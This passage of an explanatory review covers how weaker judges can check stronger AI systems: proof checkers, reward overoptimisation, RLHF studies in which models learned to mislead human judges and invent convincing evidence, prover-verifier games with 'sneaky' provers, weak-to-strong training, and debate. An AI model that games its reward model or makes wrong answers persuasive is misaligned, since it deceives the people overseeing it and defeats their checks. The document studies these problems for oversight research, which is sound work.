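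The participants were worse at knowing when to trust their own verdicts. On MMLU, using the assistant raised their average confidence from 54% to 80%. Their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions but was right on only 81% of those. Some participants accepted plausible-sounding false claims because they knew too little about the subject to doubt them.

Assistants have improved so much since 2022 that they would probably no longer perform between ordinary people and experts on these questions. Some later experiments gave human judges debates or critiques to help them. Others kept the expert graders and tested AI models as the judges.

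### Models checking proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models check solutions to 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three leading models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the solutions step by step. Human annotators, most of them with advanced degrees, spent over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps from 200 solutions. They marked a step correct only if it was true, properly justified and independent of any earlier mistake. By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct.

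The researchers then gave the solutions to 29 AI checkers. A checker that approved every step would agree with the annotators 58% of the time, so the researchers scored each checker by averaging the share of correct steps it accepted and the share of wrong steps it rejected. Approving every step would score 50% on this measure. GPT-5 scored 86.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 70.6%.

Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, scored 54.3%. Its published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and about 90% of the wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4 also accepted nearly all of the correct steps, along with more than half of the wrong ones. The Llama model's record on easier work would have been a poor guide to its performance on these problems. On an older test with mostly easier problems, it scored 58 out of 100 at finding the first mistake in a solution, but on the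 new problems it scored 2.5.

Some of the mistakes that checkers missed are easy to understand once somebody points them out. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation held for one input and concluded that it held in general. This is like concluding that x² always equals x because they are equal when x is 1. The human annotators objected, but an open model from ByteDance accepted the step.

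Models that were better at solving hard problems were generally better at checking answers, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking may require a minimum level of solving ability. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes most easily. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver of the three, largely failed to find mistakes in the other two models' work. These results suggest that a weaker model would struggle to check a stronger one without other help.

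The study also found, more hopefully, that all three models were almost always better at grading steps than at writing them. For each solution, the researchers compared the share of steps that the model had written correctly with the share that it later graded correctly. Scoring higher on grading is a low bar, though, because a model can match its writing score by approving every step. If six of the ten steps in a solution are right, a model that approves all ten scores 60% on both measures. Its grading score is higher if it catches a single mistake without rejecting a correct step.

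Scoring each step separately is also a generous way to measure how well a model solves problems. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were free of mistakes. The comparison shows that models can notice some of their own errors, but not that they notice enough for anyone to rely on their approval.

When OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B reasoned for longer as a checker, it rose from 61.5 to 74.6 on a score that penalises one-sided checking. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgements from a smaller model in the same family hardly helped, since a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the judgements miss.

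### Recognising facts and recalling them

A checker can test a proof step by reasoning about it, but a model that judges a claimed fact without looking it up has to rely on what it learned in training. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied this with 150 invented facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on sentences stating these facts, then asked the models to name the cure, confirm the right one and reject a wrong one.

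The models learned to recognise the invented facts before they could recall them. They could do neither with too little training, but most could do both once they had enough. The *generation-verification gap*, the difference between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them, was therefore widest at intermediate amounts of training. The gap could also reopen when the models went on to learn unrelated facts, because their ability to recall the invented facts collapsed while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

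Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in commercial models by asking about stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from different years. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. When given a proposed score, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If the model judges one right and one wrong score for the same game, and its two verdicts are independent, it accepts only the right score about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong score 2.4% of the time (0.20 × 0.12). Otherwise it accepts both or neither.

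Part of this gap comes from guessing, because random guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right but almost never produces an exact basketball score. GPT 5.4's two rates average 84%, which is what a model would get if it knew 68% of the answers and guessed the rest. That 68% is still well above the 50% it could recall.

Recognition also depends on what the wrong answers look like. Rejecting "banana" as the capital of France takes little knowledge. The commercial models rejected a random top-ten song for a given position in the music chart more easily than a song that had held that position a week earlier or later. After training on a changed fact, the open models gave the new answer but often accepted the old one as correct too. A model used as a checker could therefore approve an outdated answer.

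### Can models produce more than they understand?

These results seem to conflict with *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which argues that models can produce impressive work without the understanding that a person would need to produce it. The paper's experiments with language and images supported this claim, although the results varied with the task.

The disagreement arises partly because the studies made different comparisons. Pandit and colleagues compared a model's checking with its own solving, while West and colleagues compared models with people. Both can be right. Suppose a model proves 40% of the theorems in a test and judges 70% of proofs correctly, while people who can prove the same share judge 90% correctly. The model checks better than it solves, but it still understands less than we would expect from its proofs.

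How well someone can judge an answer also depends on the kind of task. A careful reader can work through a proof, but a person who has never learned a basketball score can't work it out by thinking harder. This may explain why longer reasoning improved the proof checkers but made little difference to how well commercial models recalled facts or recognised them overall.

Results also depend on what the checker has to do. GPT-5 scored 89.7% at deciding whether a whole competition solution was correct, but 70.6% at locating the first mistake. It could sometimes tell that a solution was wrong without finding the first mistake, and a rejection like that gives other people nothing to check.

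How well a judge finds mistakes also depends on who wrote the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the mistakes in its own solutions than in the other models' solutions. This was probably because Gemini's mistakes were harder to spot, rather than because it overlooked its own kinds of mistakes, since GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions. Mistakes may become even harder to spot when a solver has learned to win its judge's approval.

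### Judging work without a right answer

Stories and news summaries have no answer key, so researchers usually compare a judge's verdicts with those of experts. This works only if the experts agree with one another. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) had pairs of experts assess AI answers about the news and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.83 on the types of sources cited and 0.72 on whether an answer was neutral. On the direction of political bias it was 0.65, just below the researchers' minimum of 0.67.

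The experts applied detailed written standards, which senior specialists had helped develop. For neutrality, these included a flowchart with different rules for different kinds of question. The agreement therefore shows that experts can apply shared rules consistently, but not that they would have agreed without them.

The researchers also tested whether AI judges needed the standards. A judge that followed them reached 0.79 agreement with the experts on which sources were bad, measured on a similar scale. Two AI agents that had to invent their own rules reached 0.03 and 0.30. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that a capable model can't replace the experts' guidance. But the experts counted sources as bad for reasons such as being commercial, informal or state-controlled, and nobody had told the unguided agents this. Their low scores may partly reflect a different idea of a bad source rather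 than poor judgement.

Even the guided judge's ratings of the sourcing in whole answers correlated at only 0.37 with the experts' ratings. The researchers also work at Forum AI, which builds such evaluations, so an independent test would be more convincing.

Expert opinion is a better standard in some fields than in others. Goldfarb and colleagues cite Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who held that expert intuition is reliable when a field has stable patterns and experts can practise for a long time with feedback. Chicken-sexers have both advantages, but people who predict politics decades ahead have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

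*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) tested whether small models can recognise the better stories among their own. Each model wrote several stories from the same prompt and picked the best by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2, a much stronger outside judge, rated the chosen stories above single, unselected ones more often than not, and the advantage grew with the number of stories and the size of the model.

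The researchers then used such comparisons to train a small model. A fixed copy of the original model judged the new stories, using criteria that the researchers wrote and introduced one at a time. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. So a judge can help train a writer to surpass the judge's own writing, at least when people supply the criteria. But against a model twice its size, the trained model's win rate rose from 12% only to 40%, so the experiment doesn't show that a weak judge can assess a writer far above its level.

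Comparing two stories also worked better than scoring each one. When the researchers replaced the comparisons with scores, the trained model's win rate against the original on one writing test fell from 73.9% to 55.7%. For health advice, scores worked almost as well as comparisons. The researchers say this is because it is easier to settle whether an answer lists all the side effects of a treatment than whether a story has a clear plot. They also cite earlier work in which expert readers of creative writing agreed only moderately, at about 0.6 on a scale like the one above, so no judge of fiction could agree with all of them.

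### More work than reviewers can read

A competent judge may still fail if the work arrives faster than anyone can read it. Software developers propose changes to a program in *pull requests*, which a colleague usually reviews before merging them into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

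The company roughly reached the target in April 2026, when about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before, and the additional ones were larger, so the amount of code per reviewer probably more than doubled. Automated tools were reviewing more pull requests than people were, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

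Yet developers did not revert (undo) a larger share of the merged changes, and the rate of later fixes also stayed flat. This is evidence against a collapse in quality, because if much of the code had been plainly broken, someone would have had to remove it. But with twice as many changes, a flat rate still means about twice as many reverts.

It is also weak evidence about the reviewers. Suppose that 10% of the changes people write are faulty and that reviewers catch four fifths of them. The faulty changes that get through then make up 2% of everything submitted. If only 2% of the changes AI tools write are faulty and reviewers approve all of them, the figure is still 2%. Worse reviewing could therefore go unnoticed if the code improved or if automated tools caught what people missed.

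A change is also reverted only when somebody notices a fault and decides to undo the change. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and changes merged in the last months of the study had little time to cause trouble. A low revert rate also doesn't show that anyone on the team understands the new code well enough to change it safely.

The share of pull requests that get merged is an even weaker measure of review quality, because the reviewers help decide it. He et al. got almost the same estimate of the AI tools' effect when they counted only merged pull requests, which suggests that this share stayed fairly steady. But it could stay steady whether a team reads every line or approves whatever arrives. A company could test its reviewers more directly by planting known faults in some changes and counting how many they catch.

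Studies of public code differ widely on how much review takes place. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular projects, though it notes that somebody may have read the code without leaving a comment. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests that people had written with AI had received no outside review or comment. But the typical project merges almost nothing without review, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026).

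Different samples may explain part of the disagreement, and whether reviews are counted by pull request or by project can explain a lot. If nine projects each receive 10 pull requests and review them all, and a tenth merges 910 without review, then 91% of the pull requests have no review, although the typical project reviews everything.

Reviewers may also be paying less attention to what they do review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers at 224 organisations were leaving fewer comments per thousand lines of code, whether or not the code showed signs of AI help. They may have been reading less carefully, or the code may have given them less to object to.

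Projects that merge some changes unreviewed seem to choose them by risk. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that in these projects, 69% of the agents' changes to tests were merged without review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Skipping review of tests saves reviewers time on code that doesn't run in the finished product. But projects also use tests to check later changes, so an unreviewed faulty test can let other mistakes through.

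## What happens when a system is trained to satisfy a weaker judge?

A teacher who marks essays in a hurry might give slightly higher marks to longer ones. This does little harm at first, because pupils with more to say tend to write more. But once pupils notice, some will pad their essays, and their marks will rise while their essays get worse. The teacher's accuracy on last year's essays is then a poor guide to how accurate this year's marks are.

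Developers who train AI systems can put a judge in the same position. A model produces many answers, the judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. When the judge mistakenly scores an answer too highly, training favours answers like it.

### Picking the best of many answers

The simplest version of this pressure involves no training. In *best-of-N selection*, a model writes N answers to a question and the judge picks the one with the highest score. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work out what an imperfect judge loses under simple assumptions. Let G be an answer's true quality and P the judge's score. Both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and we measure both in standard deviations from their averages. Let ρ be the correlation between them, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose scores have nothing to do with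 quality. We can then split quality into two parts:

G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) · Z

Z is the part of quality that the score misses. It averages zero and is independent of P. The judge picks the answer with the highest P, so the chosen answer's Z also averages zero. That answer's expected quality is therefore ρ times its expected score. A perfect judge's score equals quality, so an imperfect judge's expected gain is ρ times the perfect judge's. In a simulation with ρ = 0.5 and N = 4,096, the imperfect judge achieved 50.2% of the perfect judge's gain.

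The best of 4,096 draws from a bell curve lies about 3.6 standard deviations above the average. If a judge's scores correlate with true quality at ρ = 0.5, the answer it picks from 4,096 scores about 3.6, but the true quality of that answer averages only 1.8. When the judge picks from two answers, the figures are 0.56 and 0.28. It therefore overrates its choice by 1.8 with 4,096 answers and by 0.28 with two, although it is equally accurate on ordinary answers in both cases. The highest-scoring answer among thousands usually owes part of its score to an unusually large mistake in its favour.

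The judge can compensate by choosing from more answers. With ρ = 0.5, it needs about 30 to match a perfect judge that chooses from 4, and nearly 3,000 to match one that chooses from 16.

### When more selection makes answers worse

In this model, choosing from more answers always helps, though slowly, because the judge's mistakes are random noise. Real mistakes often follow a pattern, like the teacher's preference for length, and the very highest scores may go mainly to answers that exploit it. For example, essays a little longer than average may be better, but the longest are mostly padding.

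Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with *reward models*, which are AI models that score answers. They treated one reward model's scores as the truth, or "gold" standard, and trained others to imitate its preferences. When they selected or trained answers to please an imitator, the imitator's score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For best-of-N selection, the gold score roughly followed the formula

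gain = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants and d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones. For large N, d is close to √(ln N). The gain in the bell-curve model also grows as √(ln N), so that model corresponds to the first term, αd. The second term, −βd², grows faster and eventually outweighs it. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance.

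Training the imitator on more comparisons may help only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the square root of the logarithm of that number fitted the results well. This quantity rises by only about 40% over that 500-fold increase.

Reddy M and Karmakar produced a similar rise and fall using short computer programs, whose quality can be measured by running them. Their judge never ran the programs and scored them only on their length and which operations they contained. A program picked at random gave the right output in about 8% of test cases. Choosing the best of 2,048 programs by running them raised this to 83%. The judge's choices were best at around 512 candidates, but at 2,048 they gave the right output in only 10% of test cases, hardly better than picking at random.

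When Reddy M and Karmakar repeated the experiment with a much larger set of possible programs, the weak judge's choices levelled off instead of getting worse, and a stronger judge's choices kept improving up to 4,096 candidates. They also had two Claude models judge Python programs without running them. The weaker judge achieved 84% of a perfect judge's performance with 2 candidates and 73% with 32, while the stronger judge showed no significant decline. These are small experiments in an early paper, and some of its predictions failed, including that correlation would indicate how much of a perfect judge's performance a judge achieves.

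A judge can give a bad program a high score even when nobody is trying to fool it. On 13% of the problems that the researchers could use for the comparison, at least one of 32 ordinary attempts produced a program that the judge rated at 0.8 or more out of 1, although it passed at most a fifth of its tests.

### Training on human approval

Many chat assistants learn partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The assistant can then learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, including any that the reward model learned from people.

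*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such training makes wrong answers more convincing. Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers to two-option questions about QuALITY's long stories. They had three minutes per question to consider the model's choice and its argument. Ten students with programming experience judged solutions to programming problems. They had ten minutes for each and could write tests and run the code. None of the judges knew whether an answer came from a model before or after RLHF.

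The researchers trained the story model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One imitated people's verdicts on arguments about such stories, and the other learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing each problem's two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

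Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their answers more often and made more mistakes in judging them:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
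| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Tossing a coin would give the wrong verdict half the time, so the readers in the first row ended up doing worse than chance.

The story models had invented evidence before training too, but after training the invented evidence was more convincing and their arguments contradicted themselves less often. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which some wrong programs passed. One such program passed every test a student wrote but only 27% of the full set. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so they had not become careless.

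Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code behind these results. During training, the model saw only a short extract from each story, and they estimated that 86–88% of these extracts did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the story, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check whether the argument was true.

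Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They re-ran only one of the three versions of the experiment and did not repeat the tests with people. The programming experiment had similar but milder problems. About 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight limit on program length may itself have encouraged dense code.

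The critics accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original experiment is still good evidence that wrong answers can become more persuasive when training can't reward the truth, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary RLHF. The reward model couldn't see the story, which makes it a fair stand-in for a judge who can't check the evidence. But the model being trained couldn't see the story either, so it is a poor substitute for a stronger solver, which might have learned to give the right answer if that had also won approval.

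Good writing may also have become a less useful sign of a good answer. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science, in *'Proof by intimidation'*, that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer and would emphasise the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he said. A reader could once doubt a clumsily written proof before checking any of it. An AI system can write like an expert whether or not its proof works, so the reader has to check the argument itself or have a program such as Lean check a formal version.

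### Training a system to be easy to check

If training can make wrong answers more persuasive, it might also make right answers easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this with school-level maths problems. *Legibility* here means how easily a weaker reader can follow and check a solution.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes a model trained only to get the right final answer. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check a solution made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from a less heavily trained model.

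The researchers then set up a game between a strong model, the *prover*, and a *verifier* that had used about a thousandth as much computing power in its initial training. Each round had three steps:

1. The researchers trained the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
2. They trained the prover to play two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned rewards for right solutions that the verifier rated highly, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.
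3. They added the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data and began the next round with fresh copies of both models.

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so Shawna is 9 and her father is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover set out the right steps but wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. By the third round its arithmetic was correct, but it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, which put Shawna at 15 and her father at 75. A verifier that learned to check only the arithmetic would catch the first mistake and miss the second.

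The sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. When the researchers attacked the verifiers separately, those with a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted every attack after the first round, at least while the tests ran. Those with a thousandth could be beaten until round four. The game worked badly with a verifier ten times smaller still, perhaps because it was too weak to check the solutions at all. It also worked badly when the verifier was as large as the prover. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it.

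Over the rounds, people also became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although only the AI verifier had taken part in the training. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as they judged the original model's, and the helpful prover solved more problems than the original model had.

The model trained with the game was less accurate than a model trained only to be right, and improved about half as much. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives their final scores as 60% and 80%, respectively. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the *legibility tax*.

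The experiment is a limited test of whether people can check a stronger solver, because the checkers could presumably have solved most of these problems themselves with more time. In a pilot study that the researchers consider potentially flawed, people seemed to get worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as the rounds went on. The game also requires an answer key, which nobody has for an unsolved problem.

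The legibility tax may be avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for its readers, and Kim and Lee tried this. Their solver got 57.0% of a set of school maths problems right. A second model, the translator, rewrote its solutions to make them easy to check and scored 56.9%. A model trained in the ordinary game scored 22.3%, but it couldn't reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap. Kim and Lee thought the translated solutions were shorter and better organised, but they didn't test whether people could check them more accurately. Even if people can, a clear proof written afterwards may not show how the solver found the answer.

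Another approach is to fix the checking procedure in advance and train only the prover. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Amit and colleagues did this in 2025 using a verifier with hand-written rules. The procedure must be sound against every possible prover, and training only makes the model better at getting correct answers accepted. This avoids the need to trust a learned verifier, but someone has to be able to write the rules.

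Many recent models learn to reason at length through training that mainly rewards correct final answers. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested how useful this reasoning is to weaker models. They took correct reasoning from 12 open models, showed longer and longer portions of it to two small models, and recorded how often the small models could finish the problem. The more accurate models tended to write less useful reasoning (the correlation between accuracy and usefulness was −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh of the 12 for usefulness.

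That is only a tendency, since Kimi K2 Thinking was among the most accurate models and also ranked first for usefulness. Helping a small model finish a correct solution is also different from helping it notice a mistake. Roytburg and colleagues found some evidence that the two kinds of help occur together in maths and logic, but less when the check depends on knowing facts.

### Correcting the judge during training

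In the prover-verifier game, the verifier improves because the researchers keep showing it the wrong solutions that fooled it. Reddy M and Karmakar tested a similar remedy in ordinary training. When they trained a model against a fixed reward model, the score it received rose, but the quality of its programs, measured by running them, fell by 90%. When they kept updating the same reward model with the results of running a tenth of the programs, final quality was six times as high as with the fixed one.

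Which answers the researchers check can also matter. In the experiments with short programs, the judge improved more from 300 results for programs it had picked than from 3,000 for random programs. This advantage disappeared on real Python code, where the judge was so weak that its choices revealed little about where it needed correcting. Simply showing an AI judge a list of its past mistakes made its scores less accurate.

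Running a program settles whether it passes a test, so these corrections were easy and reliable. A judge of legal advice or a ten-year plan has no such test, or has to wait years for the result. Debaters rewarded for winning can also learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses, and correcting those weaknesses likewise requires finding out which debater was right.

### Can a strong model learn from a weaker supervisor?

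Sometimes the weaker party's opinions are the only training labels available. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this situation by training large models on labels from small ones, which included some mistakes. The large models often did better than their supervisors, which they could not have done by simply copying them. This effect is called *weak-to-strong generalisation*. On language tasks, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level after training on labels from a much weaker GPT-2-level model. To achieve this, the researchers had to encourage GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers when they conflicted with the labels.

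The measure of success was how much of the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model the training recovered. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, and the strong model would score 90% if it trained on correct labels. If the strong model scores 80% after training on the supervisor's labels, it has recovered 20 of the 30 points, or two thirds of the gap.

This is possible because a strong model may already have most of the knowledge it needs, so it needs the labels mainly to identify the task. Suppose a supervisor sorting apples from pears puts a random tenth of them in the wrong box. A model that can already recognise both fruits will find no pattern in the mistakes, and the simplest rule that fits most of the labels is the right one. But if the supervisor calls every green pear an apple, the model can learn that rule just as easily and repeat the mistake. A judge who is impressed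 by confident writing makes the same kind of systematic mistake.

Burns and colleagues could tell that the strong models had improved because they could compare the models' answers with the correct labels. A supervisor without those labels sees only that the model sometimes disagrees with it, and can't tell whether the model is correcting a mistake or making one. The model's answers come without certificates, and the training gives the supervisor no new way to check the answers or understand the reasons for them.

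Some later research has turned to the reasoning that models write out. Roytburg and colleagues cite work from 2025 that uses this reasoning to choose what a model should learn from next, and work from 2026 that made models more capable but did not show whether their reasoning became easier to follow. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to be legible on problems with known answers will stay legible on problems without known answers, but they could not test this because they trained on only one set of maths problems.

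## Can a weaker checker succeed by questioning stronger systems?

A checker that can't judge a stronger system's answers directly may still learn something by questioning it, because a system that lies has to keep all its later answers consistent with the lie. Computer scientists have studied this since the 1980s as *interactive proofs*, in which a powerful *prover* tries to convince a much weaker checker of a claim. The checker's questions make it very unlikely to accept a false claim.

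### A blind tasting for graphs

Someone who can taste the difference between two brands of cola can prove it to a friend who can't. The friend secretly pours one of them and asks which it is. Guessing would be right about half the time, so a long run of right answers is convincing even though the friend never tastes any difference.

The standard mathematical example uses the same trick. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and two graphs are *isomorphic* if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A list of the new names is a certificate that two graphs are isomorphic. Nobody knows a type of short certificate that works for every pair of graphs that are not isomorphic, and trying every renaming is impractical because two graphs with 50 points allow about 3 × 10⁶⁴ of them.

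Suppose a prover claims that graphs G and H are not isomorphic. The checker repeats three steps:

1. Toss a coin in secret to choose G or H.
2. Rename the points of the chosen graph at random and send the prover the result.
3. Ask which graph it came from, and reject the claim if the answer is wrong.

For example, let G be a hexagon and H a pair of separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, with two lines at every point, so simple counts don't distinguish them. But however the points are renamed, only the hexagon has a single loop through all six. A prover who looks for this loop is right every time, so the procedure is complete.

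If the claim is false, G and H are isomorphic, so every shuffled copy of G is also a shuffled copy of H and is equally likely to have come from either. The prover, however powerful, learns nothing about the coin from the copy and has a 1/2 chance of answering correctly in each round. Its chance of answering correctly in all 20 rounds is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. If the prover passes all 20 rounds, the checker can be almost certain that the graphs differ, even though it has only tossed coins and renamed points and doesn't know how they differ.

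The procedure fails if the prover can see the coin, because it can then name the right graph every time.

### How far questioning can reach

Adi Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE, published in 1992, identifies the problems whose answers a weak checker can confirm by questioning a strong prover. IP is the class of problems for which the checker can do this in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. The theorem shows that the two classes are identical. Even if a computer with modest memory would need longer than the age of the universe to settle a question, a strong enough prover could convince a weak checker of the answer in a fairly short conversation.

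This covers claims with no known short certificate, such as the claim that no group of invoices adds up to £100 or that no route is shorter than the one proposed.

The method turns the claim into arithmetic. The prover states the total of a formula over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. With a suitable formula, this total is the number of switch settings that satisfy a 3-SAT list, so a total of zero proves that no setting works. For example, the formula x + 3xy has the values 0, 0, 1 and 4, which add up to 5. Suppose the prover claims the total is 7.

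The checker asks for the total as a formula in x alone, with y already added up. The true formula is 5x. To support the false total of 7, the prover needs a formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 7, such as 3x + 2. The checker then picks a random value for x, say 10, and asks the prover to justify the formula's value there, which is 32 instead of the true 50. Two different straight lines meet at one point at most, so if the checker picks from a large range, the prover will almost certainly have to defend another false total, now with one fewer variable. Once every variable has a number, the checker works out the original formula at those numbers and finds that the prover's claim is false. A formula with 40 variables has about a trillion values to add up, but the checker needs only 40 rounds.

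The theorem assumes an exactly defined problem and random choices that the prover can't predict. It also assumes a prover strong enough to compute the correct answers, which here means adding up the trillion values. For some problems in PSPACE, every known method would take the prover an impossibly long time.

The need for an exact definition rules out most questions about what people want. In the example, x stands for a switch that is either off (0) or on (1), but the checker could ask about x = 10 because it had the formula. If part of the formula were a person's opinion of a contract clause, nobody could say what that opinion would be at x = 10. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that consult a "black box", which the checker can question but can't look inside. They treat human judgement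 as such a box.

### Two opponents and one small step

A second solver who opposes the first can make up for this. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested in each setting.

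One example is a dispute about how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 64. There are 18, but suppose Alice claims 19. She has to split the range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob chooses which half to challenge. They repeat this until one number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 11 and 8 | 11 and 7 | 33–64 |
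| 33–64 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 3 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 49–50 |
| 49–50 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 49 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 49 is prime. The judge notices that 49 = 7 × 7 and rules against her. The judge has only added pairs of small numbers and tested one number. A dispute about the primes up to a billion would take 30 halvings. Alice can't avoid this, because her two counts must add up to the total she is defending, so if the total is wrong, at least one of the counts is wrong. If she tells the truth from the start, every count is right and Bob has nothing to challenge.

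Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's reply would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason, so the debaters continue until one of them has no reply that could change the judge's mind. They follow one line of argument rather than listing everything in favour of each place, and the judge relies on each side having chosen its best reply.

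In theory, a judge alone can settle problems in P, and a judge who sees one side's certificate can settle problems in NP. More rounds of reply and counter-reply extend this range, and with enough of them, perfect debaters can convince the judge of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. Questioning a single prover reaches the same limit, but the debate result still holds when the judge's opinion is a black box. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since nobody expects real AI systems to play perfectly.

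### What honesty costs

In the dispute about primes, Bob has to know which of Alice's counts is wrong, and he may have to count the primes himself to find out. On the hardest problems in PSPACE, an honest debater might need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the length of the problem, so a guarantee that depends on debaters doing that much computation is of little use when they have real computers.

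Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras therefore designed *doubly-efficient debate*, in which the honest side does little more work than solving the problem takes. Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the work takes T steps, the honest side needs roughly T × log T. Unlimited computing power doesn't help a dishonest opponent, because Bob can find any wrong step by going through Alice's work, and if her work is correct, there is none for him to name. A person could use this method to check a contract of thousands of sentences drafted by an AI system while judging only a small, fixed number of them.

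People don't always agree on such judgements, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analysed a version with uncertain answers. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves one out and predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob challenges her, the question goes to human raters, and she wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to her prediction. The final conclusion must not depend too strongly on small changes in these shares.

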